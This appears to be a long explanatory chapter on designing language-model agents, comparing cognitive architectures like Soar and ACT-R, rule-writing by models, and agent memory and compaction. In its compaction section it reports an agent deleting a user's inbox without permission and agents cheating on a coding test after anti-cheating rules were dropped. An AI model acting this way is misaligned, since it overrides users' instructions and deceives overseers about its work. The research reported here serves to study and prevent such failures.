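Anyone can read these rules and predict what the thermostat will do. A careful reader can also find gaps and conflicts. At exactly 70° no rule matches, which is harmless. At 20° with the furnace off, two rules match, and the list doesn't specify whether to call for repairs, light the furnace or do both. Such cases are easy to spot with four rules, but a refund desk needs rules for vouchers, expired cards, part refunds and foreign currencies, and each new rule can interact with all the old ones.

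Sumers and colleagues mention uses of such architectures in robots, military simulations and tutoring programs, and Soar has run in both simulations and robots. They say the approach has since lost ground in AI because it works only in domains that logical statements can describe and needs many rules in advance. Military simulation and tutoring probably suited it because manuals and textbooks already set out much of the knowledge as procedures.

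Correct rules can also be inefficient. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave Soar basic hand-written rules for filling, emptying and pouring in water-jug puzzles, where the agent has to measure out, say, one litre using unmarked jugs of three and five litres. Soar solved 84 of 100 puzzles but took an average of 27,019 decision cycles on those, when the shortest solutions averaged about eight. On the 30 hardest puzzles, it solved 14 and reached the limit of 500,000 cycles on the rest. The rules described the legal moves but gave little guidance on which to prefer. An experienced Soar programmer would have added that guidance, but working it out is a large part of the labour that puts people off.

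Teaching can replace some of the programming. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes Instructo-Soar, a Soar agent that controlled a simulated robot in a room of blocks, buttons and an electromagnet, and learned new tasks from a person's instructions in English. It began with a few primitive actions and enough knowledge of language to follow them. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later Soar agent learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way and ran on four physical robots. The instructor still has to know the task, stay attentive throughout and use phrasing the agent can parse.

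This arrangement deserves more consideration than it usually gets, because a developer can sometimes change the task to suit the rules. If the travel company replaced its free-text box with a form that lists "charged twice" as an option, the system would not need to interpret the sentence about Lisbon. Rules could handle the common cases and pass the rest to staff, although this stops being attractive once most of the mail goes to staff.

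### A rule-based agent that consults a language model

Laird's group uses Soar to control the agent and treats the language model as one of several sources of knowledge. Kirk and colleagues compare these sources. A human instructor usually gives correct and relevant knowledge, but instruction takes a lot of human effort. Search finds a correct sequence of steps if the agent knows its goal and has accurate models of its own actions, but it can't supply the goal. A language model can suggest goals and steps for almost any household or office task with little effort, but they may not fit the room the robot is in.

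Their simulated robot therefore used GPT-3 to supply knowledge that search lacks. For example, if the robot is tidying a kitchen and doesn't know where a plastic bottle on the counter belongs, it fills in a prompt template with the task, its own location and the object, below one worked example about delivering a package. GPT-3 returns a sentence stating that the goal is for the bottle to be in the recycling bin. The robot parses this sentence as it would parse one from a person, searches for actions that achieve the goal, and stores the result through chunking.

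Many of GPT-3's answers turned out to be unusable, so the next version checked them. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) call this method STARS (search tree, analyse and repair, and selection) in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*. The agent collects several likely answers to one prompt and checks each against the knowledge it would use to carry out the goal. It rejects an answer that contains a word it doesn't know, mentions an object it can't see or requires it to move something it can't grip. It then asks again using a template for that type of fault, which produces replies such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet." Finally, GPT-4 picks the most reasonable goal from a numbered list of the remaining answers.

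The experiment compared STARS with plain template prompting on three tasks. It measured how much of each task the robot completed on its own and how many words the robot needed from a person to complete the whole task.

| Task | Done alone, prompting only | Done alone, STARS | Words needed, prompting only | Words needed, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a kitchen (35 objects) | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
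| Store groceries (15 objects) | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise an office (12 objects) | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

With STARS, the person still used 76, 28 and 28 words just to set the three tasks. After that, most of their replies were a plain "yes" or "no", because they were now confirming goals instead of describing them. Most of the improvement came from checking the language model's answers. Collecting more answers without checking them left the groceries score unchanged and lowered the other two. This is unsurprising, because the robot could not have used over 70% of the raw answers it received for the kitchen, 58% for the groceries and 85% for the office.

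But in the kitchen every goal that the robot acted on was at least reasonable, and it still got more than a fifth of the task wrong. It couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one, and households differ over whether cereal goes in the cupboard or the pantry. When the researchers added three lines of context to the selection prompt, including one saying that dishes on the table were dirty, the score rose to 92.5%. So the checks catch impossible goals but not unwanted ones. On the refund desk, Soar could use a language model to break its tie between asking for approval and declining. The answer "decline" would pass a check in the style of STARS, which would confirm that the answer names one of the two operators, that the booking exists and that the agent has the tool it needs.

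The best argument for this arrangement is that, after learning the task with a person's help, the robot could repeat all of it from a two-word command without calling the language model. The model's suggestions had become ordinary Soar knowledge. The first lesson took more computation, with STARS using about 140,000 tokens on the kitchen against 41,000 for plain prompting. These results come from simulation, mostly with one run per condition, and the models are now several generations old. A current model would probably suggest fewer impossible goals, but it would have no more information about where a particular family keeps its cereal.

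*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the model's answers permanent with much less checking. When its Soar-based recommender reaches an impasse, it sends DeepSeek-V3 the user's profile, the candidates and the reason it is stuck. A converter turns the reasons in the reply into the conditions of a new production rule. In one example, the model picks *Blade Runner 2049* because the film is cyberpunk and the user likes that genre. The stored rule is broader and proposes any candidate in a genre the user prefers. This saves a call to the model next time, but when two candidates fit, the rule proposes both and the tie returns. If the model misjudged what the user wanted, the rule preserves the mistake. *CogRec* measures accuracy with hit rates and ranking scores, which would not show how many stored rules are wrong.

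### A language model that writes the rules

A developer who doesn't want a language model in the running agent can use one at design time and deploy only its output. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) took a step in this direction in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, using a model to turn an ordinary description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning and learning system could use.

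Yuan and colleagues had the model write the rules. One language model, the generator, receives a water-jug puzzle in English along with extracts from Soar's documentation and examples of working rules. It writes a rule set, which Soar runs immediately. A second call to a language model, the critic, reads the execution trace and the number of decision cycles, then suggests changes in plain English. The generator then writes another rule set, and the best one so far is added to its pool of examples. The puzzles were the same 100 used to test the hand-written rules.

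| Puzzles | Hand-written rules | Qwen, one example | NL2GenSym with Gemini | NL2GenSym with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 100% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Medium (25) | 100% | 72% | 92% | 92% |
| Hard (30) | 47% | 47% | 77% | 87% |
| Three jugs (20) | 100% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| All (100) | 84% | 66% | 86% | 91% |

NL2GenSym scored slightly higher overall than the hand-written rules, but it beat them only on the hard puzzles, where they had run out of time. In every other group, it failed on some puzzles while the hand-written rules solved them all. NL2GenSym added guidance on which moves to make, and its successful rule sets needed about 14 to 16 decision cycles on average instead of 27,019. One of them prohibits any move that leads back to an earlier state, and another favours filling the smaller jug. A person can read both and judge whether they make sense.

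NL2GenSym also had an advantage, because its pool of examples began with the hand-written rules. Without an example to copy, neither Gemini nor Qwen produced a working rule set. So the experiment shows that a model can improve on a person's rules, but not that it can write working rules without them. Models that write code as well as those of late 2026 might be able to, so somebody should repeat the test.

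Feedback from Soar mattered a great deal, since removing the critic cut the success rate by 23 percentage points. That is encouraging for water-jug puzzles, where a program can immediately check whether a jug holds one litre. But a refund rule that omits the approval condition would run without an error, and its trace would look like a quick success to a critic. To catch the omission, the developer would have to supply test cases in which the right outcome is to wait, refuse or ask. Writing those cases takes knowledge of the policy, which offsets some of the labour the model saved. Yuan and colleagues also note that real tasks are vaguer than their puzzles, and that successive rounds of criticism were costly and did not always improve the rules.

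### A language model at the centre, with structure around it

Most agents in use keep the language model at the centre. The best-known attempt to bring cognitive architecture to these agents is CoALA, a framework that Sumers and colleagues proposed. It starts by comparing language models to production systems. A production is a rule that rewrites one string as another. If *X* is a prompt and *Y*ᵢ a possible continuation, a language model can be seen as a collection of productions *X* → *X Y*ᵢ, each with a probability *P*(*Y*ᵢ | *X*). Researchers once turned production systems into agents by adding memories and decision procedures, and CoALA does the same with language models.

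The framework describes an agent in three parts:

- Its memories are a working memory for the current situation and a long-term memory, which it divides as Soar does into procedural, semantic and episodic.
- Its actions are either external, such as calling a tool or moving a robot, or internal, such as retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something it has learned.
- Its decision loop alternates between planning, in which the agent proposes and evaluates possible actions and selects one, and execution.

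The vocabulary is useful for finding out what an agent lacks. A developer can ask where the refund agent's episodic memory is, or whether anything evaluates a second option before the first goes ahead. But the underlying comparison between productions and language models is less exact than it looks. A production has a readable condition that either matches or doesn't, while a language model gives every continuation some probability for reasons nobody can read. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge this opacity as the main disadvantage. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* adds that CoALA leaves open how to build the agents it describes.

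*Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) describes one way of building them, the Structured Cognitive Loop, and reports an experiment on it. The loop confines the language model to proposing actions. Each pass begins by retrieving the task's state from an external memory. The model then proposes an action and must cite the stored facts that support it. A control module in ordinary code checks the preconditions, rejects a call that the agent has already made, and decides whether the task is finished. The action runs only after these steps, and its result goes back into memory. The control module is a small governor in Fan and Lan's sense.

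In one of the three test scenarios, the agent chooses a destination by temperature. A typical rule is to pick San Francisco if it is above 77°F, otherwise Miami if it is above 82°F, and otherwise New York. In the other two, the agent sends an email only if the recipient is in a contact list, or generates an image only if a condition holds. Kim compared the Structured Cognitive Loop with ReAct and three ReAct variants, using the same model and tools for all. Each agent ran 360 episodes, made from 12 templates per scenario. The loop succeeded in 86.3% of them, ReAct in 74.1%, and the best variant, which could retrieve documents, in 76.8%. The loop made 0.47 redundant tool calls per episode, compared with 0.96 for ReAct. In one trace, ReAct looked up Miami twice, misread the earlier result and chose New York.

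The ablations are more informative than the headline result. In the temperature scenario, success was 80.1% without the external memory and 78.6% without the control module, and removing both brought it close to ReAct's level. Each part therefore contributed something, and architects' arguments usually lack this kind of evidence. The 12-point lead over ReAct would have a margin of error of about six points either way if the episodes were independent, but the 360 tasks came from 36 templates, so the margin is probably wider. Kim doesn't name the model and calls the study preliminary. The baselines also seem to have had no controls in ordinary code, which would make them demos rather than harnesses by de Macedo's definition. A stricter test would give ReAct a cache for repeated calls and a stopping rule, then measure how much of the lead remains.

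*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) provides evidence on how much authority the structure around the model should have. When requests were phrased in familiar ways, an agent with only the raw transcript completed 41% of episodes under a strict standard. Adding a text checklist raised this to 62%, and a gate that enforced the state of the task raised it to 100%. With new wording, the scores were 50%, 61% and 78%, and when the test also included ambiguous messages, the gate scored 50%. The gate performed best in every test, but it works only if the task state has been identified correctly. For example, a gate that holds refunds above $200 doesn't help if the agent has recorded the complaint about Lisbon as a question about luggage.

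### Tool calls without generated text

Kim's control module checks what the model wrote, whereas *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) describes agents in which the model doesn't write anything. The term "System 1" comes from psychology, where it means fast, single-step judgement. The agents run on a hospital's or laboratory's own computers and call software tools for imaging and biomedical research, where an invented setting can spoil an analysis without causing a visible error.

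The agent turns each tool call into a series of multiple-choice questions. A decision model reads the request, the question and a finite list of options, and returns a probability for every option in one pass. The first question is which tool to use, with "none of these" among the options. If the probabilities of the two leading tools are within 0.3 of each other, the agent asks a further question to separate them. This catches close choices, such as 55 to 45, that go unnoticed in an ordinary language-model loop. The agent then asks whether the chosen tool can do what the user wants, and declines if the probability is below 0.5. Next, ordinary code called the compiler gathers candidate values for the tool's arguments from the request and the tool's formal description, including simple conversions such as a number written as a word. The decision model chooses among these values. If the request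 lacks a required value, the agent asks the user for it with a fixed message.

Tzanis and Klontzas tested six decision models against nine language models that an institution can run locally, each with reasoning switched on and off. The tests used 157 tools, and the main benchmark had 1,952 requests. The best System 1 agent got 93.9% of them completely right, compared with 91.3% for the best language-model agent, though the weakest got only 81.4%. None of the System 1 agents' 10,888 calls contained an invented value, whereas between 5.5% and 19.7% of each language-model agent's calls did. The difference was largest on 174 further requests that left out a value the tool required. System 1 agents correctly asked for the missing value in 86% to 94% of these, while no language-model agent did so in more than 5.7%.

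The count of invented values was zero across 10,888 calls because an agent that can only choose from a list can't produce a value that isn't on it, however many calls it makes. It can still choose wrongly. System 1 agents sometimes picked the wrong tool or put a value from the request in the wrong argument, and in two to six cases per agent they filled a missing argument with some other value the user had mentioned. If a customer's message contains two booking numbers, such an agent could refund the wrong one, and this measure would not count the error as an invented value.

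The comparison also leaves out large cloud models, which sensitive patient data ruled out but which a travel company would probably use. Five of the six decision models are still built on language models that also appear in the comparison. But a System 1 agent doesn't produce free text, so it can't explain a refusal to an angry customer, draft a policy or suggest a remedy that nobody listed. It is best thought of as a replacement for the step in the loop that turns a decision into a tool call.

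### Copying known designs or searching for new ones

Wherever the language model sits in the design, someone or something has to choose the parts around it. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* favours using known designs from cognitive science and AI as templates. It defines a template as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where the vertices *V* are language models or tools and the edges *E* carry the output of one to the next. The graph has no cycles, so a loop such as ReAct's is a template that runs repeatedly.

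The practical argument is that there are too many possible graphs to try, and in a field like healthcare there is too little data to evaluate them. A known algorithm also comes with knowledge of how it compares with others. For example, a robot might have to deliver a parcel to an unknown office. Under posterior sampling, it picks an office that might be right, tries it, and updates its beliefs. Under information-directed sampling, it may first visit the building's directory, which can't be the right office but reveals which one is. Theory suggests the second method should do at least as well. When researchers built language-model agents on both templates and had them play a number-guessing game like Wordle, the results followed the same order. This preliminary study covered only one game, but it is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether what is known about an algorithm still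 holds when it is used as a template for a language-model agent.

A weaker argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method is best for every problem. The theorem averages over all possible problems, including vast numbers that no agent will ever face, so it doesn't rule out one design being best for most office work. Some templates have also become less necessary. Many developers used to have one model call break a problem into parts and others solve them, but the same paper acknowledges that newer reasoning models can often do both on their own.

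The alternative is to let machines search for a design. Fan and Lan review two systems that do this, ADAS and AFlow, and other researchers have used genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning to improve the connections between modules. Search can find combinations that no psychologist has described. A developer can also run it again when a new model comes out, which answers Sutton's objection to hand-built structure better than any template does. The two approaches are less opposed than they sound, because a search can start from a template, as defenders of templates point out. NL2GenSym did roughly this when it began with hand-written rules and found better ones.

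They differ when the score leaves something out. A search keeps whatever raises its score. If the travel company scored designs by cases closed per hour, the request for staff approval would count as a delay, and a thorough search would remove it. Templates don't prevent this, but a person who copies one can at least see each part and know why it is there. It seems safest to use search on the parts whose results a program can check, and to prevent it from changing approval limits.

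### Choosing for a particular agent

The studies used different tasks, models and baselines, so a developer can't rank the arrangements by comparing their percentages. They do show where each arrangement tends to fail, and the developer can choose the one whose failures are easiest to tolerate. For the refund desk, that is probably a language model to read the messages and write the replies, multiple-choice selection for the tool calls, and a few hand-written rules for identity and approval. A warehouse robot that repeats the same tasks every day would benefit more from a rule-based core that queries a language model and stores the answer.

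| Choice | Gain | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, no language model | People can read every rule and predict its effect | Experts must write or teach all the knowledge | A request that no rule covers, or a slow search for lack of guidance |
| Rule-based agent that consults a language model | Less instruction, and no model calls once the agent has learned the task | Checks for each kind of bad answer, and many tokens during learning | A workable answer that isn't what people wanted, which the agent then stores |
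| Language model that writes the rules | Readable rules, with no model in the running agent | Test cases with known outcomes, and repeated rounds of correction | Rules that pass the tests but omit a condition nobody tested |
| Language model at the centre, with external memory and control | Handles free text and unfamiliar requests | Extra software, which needs retesting with each new model | A poor proposal that meets every precondition, or a control that acts on a misread state |
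| Decision model in place of generated tool calls | No invented values, and a probability for every choice | A formal description of every tool, and another component for anything open-ended | The wrong choice among genuine options |

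## Giving the agent a memory that can be inspected

A language model can follow the refund desk's approval rule only if the rule is in its context when it chooses an action, and a supervisor can correct an agent's false belief only if the agent stores it where a person can find it. Both depend on what the agent stores, what it drops and what prompts it to retrieve a stored item.

### What a full context loses

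The refund agent's context holds its standing instructions, the tool definitions, the customer's messages, the model's thoughts and every tool result. A short case fits in the context, but a dispute that runs for weeks may not. When the context nears its limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work, then discard the old text and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

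Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, without asking first. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. In an explanation that Willison reproduces on his weblog, Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction to suggest deletions and wait.

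Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b an inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", and ran 100 sessions. The agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing, compared with 8% of those where it was kept. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the violations from 30 to 13, so an agent may still disobey an instruction that has been restored to its context.

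Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept 17% of such side constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary. The 17% figure is probably too low for a good commercial agent. Most of the summarising models in those tests were small, the constraint usually appeared only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material, and two of the methods didn't use a language model to summarise and kept almost nothing.

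The 81% is an average, and the variation behind it matters more to a supervisor. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the statements about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions.

Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked for constraints to be included. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted nearly all three. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

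Task scores reveal little of this. For the two models with million-token windows, scores barely changed with the timing of compaction, because the agent could recover its progress by rereading its files. It could not recover the rules this way, since they existed only in the context. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such an error from the compacted context alone.

The best remedy so far is to extract the constraints in a separate step and append them to whatever summary the compactor produces. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the constraints survived. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that constraints are lost because the text is rewritten, not because it is shortened, since replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. That comparison is weaker evidence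 than it looks, because it measured solved tasks rather than surviving constraints. According to Salle and colleagues, both methods also kept the original prompt in the context, so neither could have lost a rule stated there.

### Searching an outside store

Memory that outlasts the context has to live outside it. MemGPT, an early design, copies the way an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk, with the context window as the fast memory. Most systems since then find stored items by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same to the current query. The store then ranks its entries by a score, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) writes in a general form:

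score(*q*, *m*) = *w* · cos(*v*_q, *v*_m)

Here *v*_q and *v*_m are the vectors for the query and the memory, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, represents the memory's importance. Conventional systems set *w* to 1 for every memory. The harness pastes the highest-scoring memories into the model's prompt.

This gives the refund agent access to last year's correspondence without including all of it in every call, and gives a supervisor a list of entries to read. It doesn't guarantee that the right entry is retrieved. The complaint "You took the money for Lisbon twice" resembles other complaints about Lisbon more than it resembles the rule "refunds above $200 need staff approval", so a rule retrieved by similarity may be missing from the prompt when it applies. Such rules belong in the part of the prompt that the harness always includes.

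### ACT-R's law of access

ACT-R doesn't leave access to resemblance alone. It also uses each item's base-level activation, *B*, which rises with recent and frequent use. If the past uses were *t*₁, *t*₂, … seconds ago, then

*B* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

Each use contributes less as it ages, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The chance of recalling the item depends on how far its activation lies above or below a threshold τ, with a noise setting *s* that makes the cut-off gradual:

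P(recall) = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − *B*)/*s*))

The time a recall takes is proportional to e^−*B*, so raising the activation by about 0.7 halves it.

Suppose the agent has used one fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. Their sum is 0.448, and its logarithm is −0.80. A second fact, used only once, 5 seconds ago, has the same value. With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, the agent is equally likely to recall either. If it uses neither for an hour, it will be more likely to recall the first than the second.

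| Past uses | Activation now | Chance of recall now | Activation an hour later | Chance of recall an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago | −0.80 | 62% | −3.04 | 0.6% |
| 5 seconds ago | −0.80 | 62% | −4.10 | 0.04% |

After the hour, the single use is 721 times older, while the oldest of the three uses is only 4.6 times older. Repeated use over a long period therefore protects a memory better than one recent use, though with these settings neither fact remains very useful after an hour. The full calculation also includes how well the item matches the cue and how strongly it is linked to the current contents of working memory. Laird notes that neither ACT-R nor Soar has an explicit mechanism for deleting declarative memories, but an item with low enough activation is never retrieved.

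Activations are useful for oversight because a developer can use them to work out why the agent failed to recall something. Laird describes a separation between an agent's data and the metadata that the architecture keeps about them, so the agent can't see an activation or set it directly. It can raise one only by rehearsing the item. Laird thinks it might make sense to let agents read their activations as a rough sign of confidence in a memory, but is warier of letting them change the values.

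Decay suits some knowledge much better than other knowledge. An agent should gradually forget which hotel a customer asked about in March, but a rule about refunds above $200 matters just as much after a week without any large refunds. In ACT-R the developer would write it as a production rule, because production rules don't need activation to match.

At least one memory system for language models has adopted the idea. *Memory Bear AI A Breakthrough from Memory to Cognition* (2025), its developers' own account, describes a system that combines base-level activation with a forgetting curve and moves any entry that falls below a threshold into a "pending-forget" state. Someone who reviewed the pending entries could rescue a rare but important one.

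### Facts and episodes in Soar

Soar's two declarative stores hold different kinds of knowledge and acquire it in different ways. Semantic memory holds facts apart from the occasion on which the agent learned them, such as the refund policy or the fact that a certain hotel belongs to a certain chain. A developer can load it from an existing knowledge base, and the agent can add to it only by deliberately storing a fact. Laird explains that Soar doesn't keep these facts in working memory because matching rules against working memory gets much slower as it grows.

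When several facts match a cue, Soar chooses among them by their activation, a mechanism borrowed from ACT-R. Activation also spreads along links from whatever is in working memory. In Laird's example, someone canoeing down a river who hears the word "bank" is more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a financial institution.

Soar records episodic memory automatically, storing a snapshot of the top state at the end of every decision and saving only what has changed since the previous one. To retrieve an episode, the agent supplies a partial description of a situation, such as a confirmed customer with two identical bookings, and Soar returns the closest match, favouring recent episodes. The agent can then step forwards or backwards through the episodes. Laird lists reconstructing and debugging a course of action among the uses of episodic memory, and a supervisor could replay a past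 refund in the same way.

However, snapshots leave out the substates that Soar creates at an impasse, so replaying the refund episode would show the request, the bookings and the final choice but not the reasoning that settled the tie. A developer can also exclude parts of the state to save space, and retrieving old episodes gets slower as the store grows.

People often cite Generative Agents, the simulated village, as a language-model system with episodic memory, although its developers didn't use the term. The system logs each character's observations, retrieves them by a mixture of recency, importance and relevance, and periodically generates more abstract reflections from them. Cognitive-architecture researchers have checked the system against the features they expect of an episodic memory.

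| Expected feature | Generative Agents |
|---|---|
| Stores experience automatically | Partly: a periodic process evaluates memories and saves some of them |
| Records what happened to this agent | Yes, though in the third person |
| Distinguishes remembering from present experience | Unclear |
| Divides experience at natural boundaries | No: reflection follows a fixed schedule, such as every 100 observations |
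| Allows episodes of different lengths | Yes, in reflections |
| Retrieves by cue | Partly: objects in the scene act as cues |
| Retrieves spontaneously | Yes |
| Retrieves deliberately | No |
| Matches the original context of the event | Partly: it uses similarity of meaning instead |

The last feature makes a person remember an old house when they walk back into it. For a refund desk, the more serious gaps are in deliberate retrieval and in telling past from present. Before paying, the agent should search for an earlier refund on the same booking, and it shouldn't mistake last month's approval for today's. A developer could supply both abilities with an ordinary database of dated cases and an instruction to query it. The checklist helps developers notice these needs, but the agent doesn't necessarily need a psychologist's version of episodic memory to meet them.

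### How one solved problem becomes a rule

Facts and episodes affect a Soar agent only after a rule retrieves them. Chunking removes that step by compiling the reasoning into a rule. When a substate produces a result, Soar looks at the working memory elements tested by the rule that created it. Elements that belong to the original state become conditions of the new rule. For elements that arose inside the substate, Soar repeats the process on whatever created them until only elements of the original state remain.

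The agent broke the tie between ask-for-approval and decline using a preference from the policy it had retrieved. It had retrieved that policy with a cue built from the customer's reason and the mark showing that the request was over the limit. The new rule is therefore roughly to prefer ask-for-approval if the request concerns a duplicate booking, is over the limit, and has both operators as candidates. With the next such customer, the agent reaches no impasse and doesn't need to search the policy.

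According to Laird, the latest version of chunking guarantees that a new rule follows from what the substate did and applies no more widely than that reasoning justifies. This prevents mistakes in compiling the rule, but not in the reasoning behind it. Suppose the cue had specified the policy on large refunds but left out the reason for the request, and semantic memory had returned the entry on missed flights, which the company never refunds. The agent would rank decline first. Since nothing in that chain tested the reason, the new rule wouldn't test it either, and Soar would decline every later large request in which the two operators competed. The rule would thus repeat one customer's mistaken refusal for later customers, and prevent the impasse that might have led the agent to look again. *CogRec*'s film rule, which extended one recommendation to a whole genre, went wrong in a similar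 way.

Chunking also requires decisions in the substate to be deterministic, so that the same situation always gives the same result. Soar therefore doesn't use it where the choice depended on numeric preferences. A language model consulted in a substate may well answer differently on a second try, so a developer who lets Soar compile its answer is making one sample permanent, and should at least query the model several times first.

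ACT-R adopts new rules more slowly than Soar. It combines pairs of rules that fire in sequence, gives the combination a low utility, and raises the utility each time the agent learns the same rule again. The agent must learn a bad rule several times before using it in place of the original pair, whereas Soar can use a chunk straight away.

Chunks can also make the agent harder to correct. A chunk incorporates the fact retrieved in the substate and no longer consults the entry in semantic memory. If the company changes its refund policy and somebody edits that entry, the chunk keeps applying the old policy. A developer can find and remove the chunk because it is a readable rule, but only if they know to look for it.

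### Competing for a small workspace

LIDA starts from the problem of deciding what deserves attention. Coalitions of codelets, which are small processes that each watch for something specific, compete to get their content into a small workspace. The design comes from global workspace theory, an account of attention and consciousness in people.

On the refund desk, the items competing for the workspace might be the customer's anger, the second booking and a note that the hotel has already issued a credit. If the note wins, planning, memory and reply drafting all receive it at once, and the agent doesn't apologise for an error that the hotel has already put right. Fan and Lan count a channel that passes messages between components as a workspace only if space is scarce, content competes for it, the winning content goes to every component, and the system learns from the outcome.

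Making candidates compete for a place in the context can be useful even with a million-token window. Models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long context, according to earlier work cited by Salle and colleagues. Competition also leaves a record of which candidates lost. If the agent missed the hotel's credit, a log of the candidates would show whether it had never found the note or had found it and ranked it too low, two faults that need different repairs.

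*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad et al., 2026) describes a broadly similar agent, though without LIDA's learning. The agent keeps separate factual and emotional memories. It picks 30 emotional memories by similarity to the situation, keeps the 10 with the highest salience, and logs changes to its memory. In three invented conflicts, such as a friend's betrayal of a secret, it retrieved 9.3 of the 10 memories that the researchers had marked as critical, compared with 5.0 when it ranked memories by similarity alone. Five raters gave the full version's answers the highest average score, but the differences between versions weren't statistically significant, and a test with only three scenarios was unlikely to show more. The critical memories probably had high salience scores to begin with, in which case ranking by salience would retrieve most of them almost automatically.

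Limits on what an agent may do should not have to compete for space in its memory. If an approval rule competes with an angry customer's message, the message will sometimes displace the rule.

### What learned memory policies score

Most memory systems for language-model agents began with hand-written rules about what to save. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards learning those decisions through reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good outcomes. Two of the best-known systems differ in how much they learn.

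Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained one model to manage a memory store and another to answer questions from it. For each new piece of information, the manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. The second model receives 60 retrieved entries, selects the relevant ones and answers. Both learn from whether the final answer exactly matches the right one, so nobody has to label individual memory decisions. Training needed only 152 questions. The main test was LoCoMo, which consists of questions about conversations of roughly 600 turns.

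*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgeMem, which gives a single model six tools. Three of them add, update and delete entries in long-term memory, and the other three retrieve entries into the context, summarise parts of the context and filter out irrelevant messages. In training, the agent first meets useful information in casual conversation. The harness then clears the agent's context and sends it distracting messages before it receives the task. After training on one question-answering dataset, the agent was tested on five benchmarks, including household chores, science experiments and planning puzzles.

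| System and base model | Test | Best rival system | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | LoCoMo | 45.7 (Mem0) | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Memory-R1, Qwen 2.5 7B | LoCoMo | 53.3 (Mem0) | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| AgeMem, Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of five | 37.1 (Mem0) | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| AgeMem, Qwen 3 4B | Average of five | 45.7 (A-Mem) | 45.6 | 54.3 |

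The LoCoMo figures are scores from a language model acting as judge. The "without" column describes a different kind of model for each system. For AgeMem, it is a model that had the tools but no training in using them. That model did no better than existing systems, so the training clearly helped. For Memory-R1, it is a model trained to imitate GPT-5, and this model did nearly as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Most of Memory-R1's lead over Mem0 therefore seems to come from training the models for the task, whatever the method.

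Learning also makes the policy harder to inspect. A person can still read AgeMem's entries and its log of tool calls, but the reasons for saving one thing and not another lie in the model's parameters. The training signal is coarse because every step in a run gets the same credit for the final result, including steps that didn't help. The trained agents rarely deleted anything, averaging 0.08 deletions per task for one model and 0.22 for the other.

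Scores on the standard tests have since risen close to the maximum. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval, another test of memory across long conversations. The next-best systems scored 92.5% and 94.9%. Switching the underlying language model changed the LongMemEval score by at most 3.4 points, which supports the developers' view that the memory store matters more than the model.

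Mem0 scored 45.7 on LoCoMo in one of these comparisons and 92.5 in another, so the software version, the underlying model and the marking must affect the score a great deal. A LoCoMo conversation also averages only about 26,000 tokens, which a current model could read in full without any memory system. The questions only test recall of what somebody said, so an agent could answer nearly all of them correctly and still lose the instruction not to delete emails.

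### Correcting false and planted memories

When an agent keeps its knowledge in an outside store, a person can find a false entry, change it and see the change take effect at the next retrieval. A person can't do this with knowledge held in the model's own parameters. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) contrasts editing a store directly with machine unlearning, which is further training to suppress a fact. Being able to correct entries directly is the strongest argument for an inspectable memory, and it applies to a plain database as much as to Soar.

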